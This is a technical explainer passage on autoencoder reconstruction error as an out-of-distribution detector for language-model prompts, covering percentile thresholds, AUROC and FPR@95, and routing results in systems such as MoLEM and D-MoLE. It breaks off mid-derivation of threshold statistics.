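# Autoencoder Reconstruction Error as an Out-of-Distribution Detector for Language Model Inputs: Percentile Thresholds and Where They Fail

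## What the detector measures and what counts as an error

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector identifies inputs to a machine learning system that do not resemble a given body of familiar data. One way to build such a detector for a language model that takes little compute is to train a second, much smaller neural network to copy the numbers that the language model computes on familiar inputs. If the small network copies the numbers for a new input poorly, that counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The system's designers choose a fallback, which is what the system does with such an input. It may refuse, hand the input to a person, or switch off a specialised add-on and leave the work to the unmodified model.

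### From a prompt to one vector

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers, often several dozen, then revises these lists, with each layer updating a token's list using information from other tokens. A token's list at a given layer is its hidden state, a vector that typically has a few thousand entries. A prompt of 200 tokens yields 200 hidden states per layer, but a detector that works on single vectors needs just one.

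The usual shortcut is to use the last token's hidden state. In most current language models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the last can reflect the whole prompt. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*, call this vector the prompt-end feature and take it from the model's last layer to decide which of several trained add-ons suits a prompt.

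Alternatives include averaging the hidden states over all tokens or taking the largest value in each dimension. The choice affects what a detector can detect. Ten strange tokens in a prompt of 200 make up 5% of the average, so they may hardly change it, while a single token can sharply increase a maximum. *AP-OOD* (2026) replaces the plain average with attention pooling, which gives some tokens more weight than others.

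### Copying through a bottleneck

The copying network is an autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder $f$, maps a vector $h$ with $d$ entries to a shorter vector, the code. Its second half, the decoder $g$, maps the code back to a vector $\hat h = g(f(h))$ of the original length. The narrowest layer in between is the bottleneck. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the vector and its copy:

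$$e(h) = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} (h_j - \hat h_j)^2$$

Training adjusts $f$ and $g$ to make the average error on familiar vectors as small as the bottleneck allows. The detector flags a new input when $e(h)$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Some systems divide the sum in $e(h)$ by $d$, which doesn't change which inputs are flagged as long as $\delta$ is also divided by $d$.

A small example shows why unfamiliar vectors are reconstructed less accurately. Suppose that vectors have two entries and that the entries are equal in every familiar vector, as in (1, 1) or (4, 4). A bottleneck one number wide is enough for these, since the code can hold the shared value and the decoder can write it out twice. But the code has no room to record that the entries of (3, 1) differ. The closest copy with equal entries is (2, 2), so the error is 1 + 1 = 2. The same reasoning applies to real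 hidden states, where the line of equal entries becomes a surface, probably a curved one, in a space of thousands of dimensions. *Expert Gate* (Aljundi, Chakravarty and Tuytelaars, 2016) describes the code as sensitive to the variations that occur in the training data and insensitive to changes at right angles to them, which are the changes that the reconstruction error measures.

The width of the bottleneck therefore has to be chosen carefully. If it is as wide as the input, the network can learn to pass every vector through unchanged, and the error then carries no information. If it is too narrow, the network reconstructs even familiar vectors poorly. Training uses only familiar vectors, so it does not directly raise the error on unfamiliar ones. Designers rely on the narrow bottleneck to do that as a side effect, but this can fail. In the experiments of *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder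 Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018), autoencoders sometimes reconstructed unfamiliar images better than many familiar ones.

### Familiar to what?

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the autoencoder's training data, and OOD if it comes from a different source. That training data might be a few thousand mathematics problems, whereas the language model has usually been trained on a large part of the web. A question about tenancy law is then OOD for the detector, even though such questions are routine for the model. In Yu and colleagues' system, for instance, "OOD" means only that a prompt matches none of the add-ons' training domains. The system then falls back on the pretrained model, which may handle the prompt well.

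A model can still be accurate on inputs that the detector flags. Arora, Huang and He (2021) show this in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* with a different detector, which scores a text by its perplexity (roughly, how improbable the text is under a language model). They trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews, and its accuracy was 93.8% on film reviews and 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Yet in 98.7% of random pairs of one film review and one Yelp review, the detector scored the Yelp review as more unusual. The detector did about as well (94.6% of pairs) on two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another, but there the classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%. How well the detector separated the datasets therefore did not show whether the classifier would become less accurate.

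OOD inputs also vary in how far they are from the familiar data. Far OOD inputs differ plainly in topic or form, while near OOD inputs differ only slightly. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), a software library for classifying text, uses a finer scale with four levels. The closest inputs belong to categories held out of training that share a broader heading with the familiar ones. The next level is held-out categories under other headings, followed by texts from a different dataset and domain, and finally synthetic gibberish. A detector that catches only the gibberish is of little use, and a single average over all four levels can hide this failure.

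Out-of-distribution inputs differ from the training data in kind as well as in distance. Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into semantic features, which bear on the label a classifier must predict, and background features, whose distribution doesn't depend on the label. A change from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "beautifully" still signals praise while "book" replaces "movie". A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system is a semantic shift.

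An autoencoder trained on hidden states uses no labels, and its error sums differences in every dimension, whether they come from meaning or layout. It will therefore probably flag some familiar problems in an odd format and pass some new kinds of problem in a familiar format. The perplexity detector, which also uses no labels, showed this pattern. It ranked 97.9% of pairs correctly when both sources were film reviews of different lengths, but only 60.2% when the out-of-distribution texts were news stories from unseen categories.

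### Two errors, and the numbers that summarise them

With a threshold in place, every input falls into one of four cells.

| | Error at or below the threshold | Error above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **In-distribution input** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
| **OOD input** | false acceptance | correct flag |

The false-acceptance rate is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector accepts, and the false-rejection rate is the fraction of in-distribution inputs that it rejects. If the detector rejects 45 of 900 in-distribution prompts and 70 of 100 OOD prompts, the false-rejection rate is 5% and the false-acceptance rate is 30%. Raising the threshold lowers the false-rejection rate and raises the false-acceptance rate, though either may stay the same.

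Designers choose a percentile threshold to control the false-rejection rate. They hold out some in-distribution examples from training as a validation set, compute the reconstruction error of each, and set $\delta$ so that a chosen share of these errors, often 95%, falls at or below it. At 95%, roughly 5% of in-distribution inputs should be falsely rejected. This calculation uses no OOD inputs, so the false-acceptance rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

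Researchers who compare detectors often want a number that does not depend on a threshold. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots one rate against the other as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input has a larger error than a random in-distribution one (a tie counts half):

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\left[e(h_{\text{out}}) > e(h_{\text{in}})\right]$$

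An AUROC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The percentages of pairs in the film and news examples above are AUROC values.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is one point on the ROC curve. In the usual convention, which *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) follows, it is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. A system with a 95th-percentile threshold operates close to this point. Some papers treat OOD as the positive class instead. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) uses FPR@95 for the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, and the metric that Arora and colleagues call FAR95 follows the same convention. The two quantities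 can differ widely for the same detector, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which convention each one uses.

A good AUROC does not determine the error rates at a particular threshold. Suppose that 90% of familiar inputs have smaller reconstruction errors than every OOD input, and the other 10% have larger errors than all of them. The AUROC is 0.9, but a threshold at the 95th percentile of familiar errors is higher than every OOD error, so the detector accepts all the OOD inputs. Now suppose instead that 10% of OOD inputs have smaller errors than every familiar input, and the other 90% have larger errors than all of them. The AUROC is again 0.9, but the same percentile threshold gives a false-acceptance rate of 10%.

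AUROC and the false positive rate also diverge in real results, though less sharply. The 2018 experiments with Mahalanobis distance used separate autoencoders, each trained on images of a single handwritten digit. Reconstruction error gave nearly the same AUROC for the digits 5 and 9 (0.920 and 0.916), but the false positive rate at the 95% setting (FPR@95) was 27% for 5 and 51% for 9. *AP-OOD* reports a case where the detector with the better AUROC has the worse FPR@95. With Pythia-160M, a small language model, and 4chan posts as the out-of-distribution text, attention pooling had a much better AUROC than perplexity (88.0% against 65.1%) but a worse FPR@95 (88.3% against 72.7%).

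Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object for this reason to evaluations that give little thought to the threshold. They propose another metric, the area under the threshold curve, which penalises scores that separate the two groups only narrowly. For a system whose threshold is already set, though, the relevant figures are the two error rates at that threshold.

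### Where the method comes from

In the early 1990s, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* applied this idea to a self-driving vehicle. A network took in a small camera image and produced a steering direction, and Pomerleau added outputs that rebuilt the image from the same hidden units. There were so few of these units that the network could encode only features that were frequent in training, such as the edges of a one-lane road. Over a quarter of a mile in which a one-lane path turned into a two-lane street, the reconstruction error (here based on correlation, not squared distance) had a correlation of 0.92 with the steering error. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one short stretch of road, and the steering and reconstruction outputs were trained on the same images. An autoencoder attached to a pretrained language model doesn't share the model's training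 data, so an input that is new to the autoencoder may be familiar to the model, or the reverse.

Others soon used the error itself to detect novelty. *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995) built a classifier on the expectation that a network trained only on positive examples would reconstruct them accurately and negative ones badly. Hanson, Kuhn and Santoso, with colleagues at Siemens, trained a network on measurements from healthy electric motors and found larger errors on faulty ones. *Document classification on neural networks using only positive examples* applied a bottleneck network to word-frequency vectors to select relevant documents from a collection.

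The closest predecessor of the detectors for language models is *Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection*, by Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018). Their dialogue system covered eight domains, including car navigation, weather and music search, and had to detect requests outside them. They had 5,755 in-domain Korean sentences and 2,200 out-of-domain ones about finance, study, small talk and similar topics, and used only the in-domain sentences for training. They first trained a recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, to classify each sentence by domain. They then took the network's last hidden layer as a 300-number summary of the sentence and trained an autoencoder with a 150-number bottleneck to reconstruct the summaries.

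The detector's equal error rate, meaning the rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent, was 7.02%. Four other detectors on the same summaries had equal error rates between 10.9% and 20.3%. The choice of summary mattered more than the choice of detector, since an autoencoder on plain averages of word vectors had an error rate of 34.15%. The error rate rose as Ryu and colleagues trained the system on more domains, from two up to seven, but dropped with the eighth.

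The 7.02% is probably somewhat optimistic. Finding the threshold at which the two error rates are equal requires labelled foreign sentences, which designers don't have when they set the threshold for a system in use. Ryu and colleagues also reported only the best result from several optimisation methods and layer sizes, and they split their data into training and test sentences with no validation set. They observed that reconstruction errors were low for familiar sentences and high for foreign ones "on average", so the two groups could still overlap.

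*Expert Gate* used the error to choose between networks, which is closer to its use in Pomerleau's vehicle. Aljundi and colleagues trained a separate expert network for each of several image-recognition tasks and, alongside each expert, a small autoencoder with 100 hidden units. The autoencoders worked on features from AlexNet, an image-recognition network. A new image went to the expert whose autoencoder reconstructed its features with the smallest error. All the autoencoders used the same input scaling to keep their errors comparable. With three tasks (indoor scenes, birds and flowers), the gate chose the right expert for 99.2% of test images. With six tasks it averaged 97.6%, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that, unlike the gate, had the data of all six tasks at once.

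These are strong results for a comparison between autoencoders. But every test image belonged to one of the tasks, and the gate always picked an expert, so the experiment did not measure how well a fixed cutoff would work on images from outside those tasks. Yu and colleagues still select the autoencoder with the smallest error, but add such a cutoff, a 95th-percentile threshold for each autoencoder.

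## Experiments in working systems: design and measured error rates

Yu and colleagues built MoLEM to teach a language model new subjects one after another without damaging its existing abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's own weights, does this badly. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion weights, this way on mathematics, then science, then programming, its accuracy on math problems rose from 30.4% to 57.2% after the math stage but fell to 12.8% by the end. MoLEM leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a separate group of modules for each subject. A set of autoencoders selects which group, if any, to use for a given prompt.

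A system that chooses among several groups can reject a familiar prompt, accept one from outside all the subjects, or send a prompt to the wrong group, such as a math prompt to the science modules. In that example, the science autoencoder has made a false acceptance, since its training data contain no math prompts.

### One prompt through MoLEM

Each domain supplies 3,000 training prompts. The math and multiple-choice science questions come from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, and the programming problems come from the KodCode dataset. Yu and colleagues run each prompt through the frozen model once, keep the 2,560-entry prompt-end feature, and train one autoencoder per domain on these vectors. Its layers narrow from 2,560 units to 512 and then to a bottleneck of 128, and widen again in the same steps. Each autoencoder has about 2.8 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the language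 model.

Each threshold is the 95th percentile of the errors on just 100 validation prompts, so it depends on where the few largest errors happen to fall.

When all three domains are in place and a user asks for the area of a triangle, the frozen model processes the question and all three autoencoders try to reconstruct its prompt-end feature. If the math autoencoder has the smallest error and that error is within the math threshold, the system activates the math group, which contains four experts and a router that picks two of them. Each expert is a LoRA adapter (a pair of small matrices whose product is added to the model's weights). The chosen experts produce eight vectors, which the system inserts right after the prompt as a kind of memory. It can make up to five more insertions while the model writes its answer. If no autoencoder accepts the question, the model answers without the add-ons.

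### Two decision rules that can disagree

Yu and colleagues describe the decision in two ways that are not equivalent. In one description, the system finds the autoencoder with the smallest error and tests only that one against its threshold. In the other, it tests every autoencoder and takes the smallest error among those that accept. Call these rules pick-then-test and test-then-pick. If domain $s$ has error $e_s$ and threshold $\delta_s$, they are

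$$\text{pick-then-test:}\quad s^* = \arg\min_s e_s, \ \text{ accept if } e_{s^*} \le \delta_{s^*}$$

$$\text{test-then-pick:}\quad A = \{s : e_s \le \delta_s\}, \ \text{ accept if } A \neq \emptyset \text{ and choose } \arg\min_{s \in A} e_s$$

Suppose a prompt has reconstruction errors of 0.9 and 1.0 in two domains whose thresholds are 0.8 and 1.2, respectively. Pick-then-test selects the first domain because its error is lower, then sends the prompt to the base model because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8. Test-then-pick uses the second domain's modules, because 1.0 is below that domain's threshold of 1.2.

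Whenever pick-then-test accepts a prompt, test-then-pick accepts it too and chooses the same domain. They disagree only when the autoencoder with the smallest error rejects the prompt and another accepts it. This can't happen if all the thresholds are equal, but each domain has its own. Domains with more varied prompts tend to have higher thresholds. Test-then-pick can therefore have fewer false rejections and more false acceptances than pick-then-test, but never the reverse. If the math autoencoder narrowly rejects a math prompt, test-then-pick can also send it to another domain with a higher threshold.

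Dividing each error by its own threshold would remove the ambiguity. The smallest ratio is at most 1 exactly when at least one autoencoder accepts the input, so the order of picking and testing would no longer matter. In the example, the ratios are 1.125 and 0.83, so one autoencoder accepts the input.

### What happened to 1,500 test prompts

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 500 new prompts per domain. With all three autoencoders in place, the system routed them as follows:

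| Test prompts | Own domain's modules | Another domain's modules | Base model (fallback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 490 (98.0%) | 0 | 10 (2.0%) |
| Science | 482 (96.4%) | 0 | 18 (3.6%) |
| Code | 458 (91.6%) | 0 | 42 (8.4%) |

The false-rejection rate averages 4.7%, close to the 5% expected from a 95th-percentile threshold. The rates range from 2.0% to 8.4%, but thresholds set on only 100 prompts vary by about this much by chance, so code is not necessarily harder to recognise. The two decision rules might have given slightly different tables. If the system used pick-then-test, some of the 70 prompts in the last column could have passed another domain's threshold.

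Because the domains were added one at a time, the experiment also tested prompts from subjects the system had not yet learned. When only the math autoencoder existed, it rejected all 1,000 science and code prompts. After the science stage, the system sent all 500 code prompts to the base model. No false acceptances in 500 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, but the separation is clearly good for these sources.

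The fallback prevented a large loss of accuracy on code. Yu and colleagues also trained a version in which all stages share a single group of modules. After the math stage, this version scored 54.4% on code and 86.6% on science, while MoLEM exactly matched the base model's 72.0% and 88.2%. Both versions had only one group of modules at that point, so they most likely differed because MoLEM's autoencoder kept the math modules from being applied to code and science prompts.

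Math accuracy was 59.2% instead of 59.8%, a loss of three problems in 500. The modules raise math accuracy by almost 30 points, so ten false rejections should result in about three fewer correct answers, which matches the loss. However, a version with a single expert showed no loss, and a difference of three problems could easily be chance.

After all three stages, MoLEM averaged 73.9%, compared with 63.5% for the base model. Most of this gain comes from math, where accuracy rose by 28.8 points. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points on code and by 0.2 points on science, or one question in 500. If the science autoencoder had rejected every science prompt, the average would hardly have changed. High overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence of correct routing, which has to be judged from the routing counts.

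### How hard the test was

The three domains differ widely in both subject and format. Science prompts include answer options, while code prompts require a program. An autoencoder could separate them by format alone, and the reconstruction error doesn't show whether it did. Multiple-choice math questions, or science questions without options, would have helped settle this, but the test set contains only the three original pairings of subject and format.

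The test prompts are also a random draw from the same datasets as the training prompts, which is the most favourable case for a percentile threshold. A math problem from a different textbook, or one typed in a hurry, might well have a larger error than anything in the validation set. Yu and colleagues kept the threshold at 95% throughout, so their results don't show how quickly false acceptances would appear at 99% or how many false rejections a stricter cutoff would add. They also didn't test the full three-domain system on prompts from a fourth subject, such as law or history, which is the case the fallback is meant to handle.

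The accuracy figures hint that the separation was not quite perfect. Yu and colleagues reported routing counts only for the order math, science, code, but they also trained in two other orders and reported accuracy after each stage. In the order that starts with science, no math modules exist at first, so every math prompt should go to the base model and math accuracy should stay at 30.40%. It was 30.80%, or 154 correct answers instead of 152. In the order that starts with code, math accuracy stayed at 30.40% after the code stage and rose to 30.80% after the science stage that followed.

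The science autoencoder probably accepted at least two math prompts, and the science modules happened to help with them. This explanation rests on the scores alone, since Yu and colleagues give no routing counts for these orders. The autoencoder may have accepted more than two, because acceptance changes the score only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Random variation in the model's answers could also explain the change, but accuracy stayed at exactly 72.00% for code and 88.20% for science until each domain was learned, which suggests that the answers were repeatable.

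If this reading is correct, the zeros in the routing table are partly due to competition between autoencoders. Once a math autoencoder exists, it has a smaller error on math prompts than the science autoencoder does, so the prompts are routed to it. The science autoencoder may still accept a few of them, but the table can't show this. That may not matter much for a system with many domains. A detector for a single domain has no competing autoencoders, so what matters is how often one autoencoder accepts prompts from other domains on its own, and the table gives that rate only for math.

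### The same idea with other features and cutoffs

Several other systems attach an autoencoder to each expert, but they differ in what they feed it and how they use the error. *Dynamic Mixture of Curriculum LoRA Experts for Continual Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most similar system, D-MoLE, which was built for a model that takes both images and text. *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (Taetz, Bleser-Taetz and da Silva, 2026) applies the method to a model that translates between written descriptions and human movement. *Remembering Transformer For Continual Learning* (Sun, Fujisawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version for image recognition that has no threshold.

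| System | What the autoencoder reconstructs | Cutoff | If no autoencoder accepts | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoLEM (Yu and colleagues) | Last token's hidden state, 2,560 numbers | 95th percentile of validation errors | Base model | 2.0% to 8.4% false rejections, no recorded misrouting |
| D-MoLE (Ge and colleagues) | Largest value in each dimension of the image and text features, 3,072 numbers | Somewhat above the range of training errors | Base model | Average final score of 82.2 on nine tasks, against 46.6 for the base model |
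| Motion-language system (Taetz and colleagues) | Average of the tokens' input vectors, 2,304 numbers | Mean plus two standard deviations of training errors | General motion adapter | Right expert for 75.5% (text to motion) and 78.3% (motion to text) |
| Remembering Transformer (Sun and colleagues) | One averaged number per image patch | None | Does not arise | 79.9% to 99.3% classification accuracy |

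The results in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Only the figures for MoLEM and the motion-language system measure routing directly.

### When the tasks are close together

For their motion-language system, Taetz and colleagues sorted captioned recordings of human movement by caption into five tasks: running, arm and hand gestures, walking, jumping and kicking, and sitting or standing. Each task had 800 training, 170 validation and 170 test recordings. The tasks were harder to tell apart than those in the other systems because all the captions are short descriptions of a moving person, so their layout differs little.

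About a quarter of the inputs in this data did not reach the right expert. The system did best on running and gestures, choosing correctly for between 83% and 84% of inputs whether it started from a caption or a movement. It did poorly on sitting or standing, at 67.5% either way. For walking, it chose correctly for 66.2% of inputs when it started from a caption and 79.9% when it started from a movement, so a recording can evidently be easier to place by its motion than by its description.

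The threshold caught few of these mistakes. With all five tasks learned, the fallback received on average about 4% of motion-to-text inputs and 5% of text-to-motion inputs. Most of the misplaced inputs, a little under a fifth of the total, must therefore have gone to a wrong expert. This estimate is rough because the two sets of figures label the tasks differently and may come from different samples. A threshold can stop an input that every autoencoder reconstructs badly, but not a walking caption that the running autoencoder reconstructs well.

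Taetz and colleagues also set their thresholds less carefully than Yu and colleagues did. They computed the mean and standard deviation of the errors from the autoencoder's training data. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training examples better than new ones, so a cutoff based on training errors tends to be too low. If the errors followed a bell curve, a cutoff two standard deviations above the mean would reject about 2.3% of familiar inputs. The observed rate of 4% to 5% is consistent with a cutoff that is too low, although a skewed error distribution could have the same effect.

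On a fixed set of inputs, adding an autoencoder cannot raise the fallback rate, because a prompt avoids the fallback if any one autoencoder accepts it. Yet in the text-to-motion experiments, the reported rate for walking fell from 9.9% to 2.0% and then rose to 8.9% as more tasks were added. Either the test samples or some part of the detector changed between stages, so small differences between these rates mean little.

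Taetz and colleagues describe a different decision rule. Their system falls back to the base model if every autoencoder rejects the input. Otherwise it activates the expert with the smallest error, even if that expert's own autoencoder rejected the input. With errors of 0.9 and 1.0 and thresholds of 0.8 and 1.2, it activates the first expert, although only the second expert's autoencoder accepted the input. The same two errors can lead to the base model or to either expert, depending on how the code applies the thresholds, a detail that is easy to overlook.

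Despite the misrouting, the system generated much better movements than sequential fine-tuning did. On a standard measure of distance from real movements, where lower is better, the routed system scored 10.4 and sequential fine-tuning scored 45.3. A single adapter trained on all five tasks together scored 1.4. Neighbouring experts probably share enough that a wrong choice is often tolerable for movement captions, so the quality of the output is a poor guide to how well the detector works.

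The motion experiments lack a false-acceptance rate for movements from outside the learned tasks. Taetz and colleagues report how often familiar inputs reached the fallback. They could have used the order in which the tasks arrived to count the unfamiliar inputs too, as Yu and colleagues did.

### A threshold that hardly seems to matter

Of these groups, only Ge and colleagues varied the threshold. They trained InternVL2-2B on nine tasks in sequence, including captioning photographs and answering questions about diagrams and medical images. For each input, D-MoLE takes the largest value in each dimension across all image features, does the same for the text features, and joins the results into one vector of 3,072 numbers. It passes this vector to autoencoders with a bottleneck of 128. Of the autoencoders that accept the input, it selects the two with the smallest errors and activates their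 experts.

Ge and colleagues then multiplied all the thresholds by factors from 0.1 to 10, without retraining anything.

| Threshold multiplied by | Average final score | Score on OCR-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.37 | 53.75 |
| 0.5 | 81.36 | 60.00 |
| 1 | 82.18 | 62.85 |
| 2 | 81.31 | 60.73 |
| 10 | 80.34 | 57.79 |

The average score changed by less than two points as the threshold varied over a hundredfold range. OCR-VQA, a set of questions about text in images, was the most sensitive task, and its score dropped whether the threshold was raised or lowered. Ge and colleagues conclude that the method is not sensitive to the exact threshold and describe it as a coarse filter.

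That conclusion holds for the inputs they used, which all came from the nine learned tasks. A threshold ten times higher does harm by accepting unfamiliar inputs, and the evaluation included none, so at most it let an unsuitable second expert join the right one. The result for the low thresholds is harder to explain. Ge and colleagues say that they set each threshold moderately above the range of training errors. If so, a threshold ten times lower should have rejected most familiar inputs and pulled the average towards the base model's 46.6, but the average stayed above 80. Either most familiar inputs had errors below a tenth of the original threshold, which would make that threshold quite loose, or the fallback seldom operated during this evaluation. In either case, the good scores came almost entirely from ranking the autoencoders by error rather than from the threshold.

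The description of the fallback is also contradictory. According to one passage, D-MoLE uses the base model when no autoencoder accepts the input. According to another, it does so when the error exceeds the threshold for "any" autoencoder. A detector built from the second passage would send nearly every input to the base model, since a medical question should exceed the threshold for photo captions. The scores rule this out, so "any" is probably a slip for "every".

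Better evidence on unfamiliar inputs comes from Ge and colleagues' test of whether training had harmed the model's general abilities. They evaluated D-MoLE on three broad benchmarks outside the nine tasks. Its score was lower than the base model's on MME (1,754.6 against 1,876.8) and MMMU (32.7 against 35.4), but higher on POPE (88.1 against 87.3). If the detector had rejected all of these inputs, the base model would have answered them and the scores would have stayed the same. The changes suggest that D-MoLE accepted a fair number of them. Like the two extra math answers in MoLEM, this is an inference from accuracy, because Ge and colleagues don't report how many benchmark inputs went to the base model. Plain sequential fine-tuning reduced the MME score further, to 1,513, so the routing did offer some protection.

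The method takes little time to run. On 1,000 medical questions, choosing the experts took an average of 0.055 seconds out of 0.52 seconds for the whole answer. These answers were single letters, so choosing the experts would take a smaller share of the total time for longer answers.

### Choosing without rejecting

The Remembering Transformer achieved high accuracy with the smallest-error rule alone. Sun and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into five tasks with two classes each, and trained an adapter and an autoencoder for every task. Each new image went to the adapter whose autoencoder had the smallest error, the rule that Expert Gate had used. The autoencoders were tiny, with a bottleneck of a single number. Average accuracy over the five tasks was 99.3%, compared with 90.9% for FeTrIL, the strongest earlier method on average.

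Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 86.1% when its 100 classes were split into ten tasks and 79.9% when they were split into twenty. Classification within each task is easier with twenty tasks because each adapter has fewer classes to tell apart. The lower accuracy probably comes from the routing, which has to choose among twice as many autoencoders.

Like Expert Gate, this mechanism always picks an expert, even for an X-ray or a page of text, though Sun and colleagues describe it as novelty detection. Their test images also all belonged to known tasks, as Expert Gate's did.

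*CLARE* (2026), a system for robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, still uses the rule of choosing the expert whose autoencoder reconstructs the input best. It applies the rule separately in each layer that has adapters, so different layers can use different experts for the same observation. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot would still get the adapters with the lowest reconstruction error, even though they were trained for other situations.

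In *COMET*, Woo, Park and Kim (2026) try to reduce errors when the router picks the wrong expert. Their system extends CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and trains each new expert to stay compatible with similar earlier ones. This raised accuracy on misrouted images by 10.8 points, to 52.5%. Such training helps when an input belongs to a neighbouring task, but less when it belongs to no known task, because no expert has been trained for it.

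### How narrow the bottleneck should be

Yu and colleagues used a bottleneck of 128 for vectors with 2,560 entries, and Taetz and colleagues used one of 512 for vectors with 2,304. Neither group reports results for other widths. The motion-language system had the wider bottleneck and the worse routing, but its tasks were also much closer together, so the comparison does not show how width affects routing.

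In *Modular Continual Learning via Zero-Leakage Reconstruction Routing and Autonomous Task Discovery*, Kermiche (2026) argues that an ordinary autoencoder trained on the high-dimensional vectors of language models tends to become an identity function, which copies familiar and unfamiliar vectors equally well. To prevent this, Kermiche proposes narrowing the bottleneck to about twelve numbers for vectors with 4,096 entries. To test the proposal, Kermiche trained autoencoders on one task (A) and measured the mean error on that task and on an unfamiliar one (B).

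| Bottleneck width | Mean error, task A | Mean error, task B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0674 | 0.2476 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 0.0010 | 0.2109 | 203.8 |
| 32 | 0.0012 | 0.2104 | 174.2 |
| 64 | 0.0011 | 0.2104 | 176.5 |

A width of four is too narrow. The autoencoder can't reconstruct even the familiar vectors, so the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar error falls sharply. At a width of twelve, the familiar error almost vanishes, while the unfamiliar error stays high.

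However, the vectors were synthetic. Kermiche generated them to imitate the hidden states of the language model LLaMA-3, placed the centres of the two tasks close together, and gave the data an intrinsic dimension of twelve, meaning that twelve numbers were enough to describe each familiar vector. An autoencoder with twelve bottleneck units did best, as one would expect. The intrinsic dimension of real prompts is unknown, so Kermiche recommends tuning the bottleneck width for each application.

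Widening the bottleneck from 12 to 64 left the unfamiliar error almost unchanged and raised the familiar error by 0.0001. The familiar error is so small that this increase lowered the ratio from 204 to 176, so the drop does not show that wider bottlenecks fail. A width of 64 is also very narrow for 4,096 entries, and testing the claim about identity functions would require widths of several hundred or more. MoLEM's autoencoders separated real hidden states well with a bottleneck ten times wider than Kermiche's, though on easy domains.

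A ratio of mean errors can also hide false acceptances, because it would stay high even if a few per cent of unfamiliar vectors had errors as small as those of familiar ones. Kermiche's routing accuracies are less striking than the ratios. In a separate comparison of possible inputs, autoencoders with a tight bottleneck routed 96.1% of cases correctly from raw pixels, 88.4% from the features of a frozen network and 83.1% from the features of a trained expert. Accuracy therefore varied by up to 13 points with the choice of input, even though the type of detector was the same. Kermiche also acknowledges that adding autoencoders to the library makes it more likely that one of them will accept a novel input.

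The cutoff in this system is not a percentile. Kermiche computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the errors on held-out familiar data and sets

$$\delta = \mu + \max(3\sigma,\, m)$$

where $m$ is a fixed minimum margin. The margin is there because of what the system does with flagged data. During training, a batch that exceeds every threshold leads the system to create a new expert, and a threshold that sits too close to the familiar errors would fill the library with near-duplicates. During use, with learning switched off, the system rejects such an input.

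Suppose the mean error is 0.0010 and the standard deviation is 0.0001. Adding three standard deviations to the mean gives a threshold of 0.0013. When Kermiche returned to task A after training on task B, the mean error on task A was 0.0014, so this threshold would have misclassified a known task as new. Adding a margin of 0.01 to the mean instead raises the threshold to 0.011, which accepts the returning task and is still far below the error of about 0.21 on task B. But it also accepts any other input with an error up to 0.011, eleven times the familiar average. When the margin sets the threshold, the share of familiar inputs that pass is also no longer fixed.

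## The mathematics of the threshold: what a validation percentile guarantees

A 95th-percentile threshold should reject about 5% of familiar inputs. The true rate may differ from 5%, by an amount that depends mainly on the number of validation inputs. We can calculate the spread of possible rates exactly without knowing anything about the autoencoder or the language model.

### From sorted errors to a rejection rate

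To set the threshold, the designer computes the reconstruction error of $n$ validation inputs, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the $k$-th smallest:

$$e_{(1)} \le e_{(2)} \le \dots \le e_{(n)}, \qquad \delta = e_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil 0.95\,n \rceil$$

With 100 validation inputs, the threshold is the 95th smallest error, and five errors lie above it. (Some software interpolates between neighbouring errors, which moves the threshold slightly.)

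On average, 6/101 of new familiar inputs, or 5.9%, exceed this threshold, slightly more than the expected 5%. The 100 sorted errors divide the number line into 101 intervals, including the unbounded one at each end. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and no two errors are equal, then a new familiar input's error is equally likely to fall into any interval. Six of these intervals lie above the threshold, which is the 95th smallest error.

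That figure is an average over all the validation sets the designer might have drawn. The designer has only one, and its 95th smallest error may be unusually high or low. Suppose the inputs come independently from one source and their errors have a continuous distribution. Let $F(x)$ be the share of familiar inputs with an error of at most $x$. Then $F(e_i)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The true acceptance rate, $F(\delta)$, is therefore the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers.

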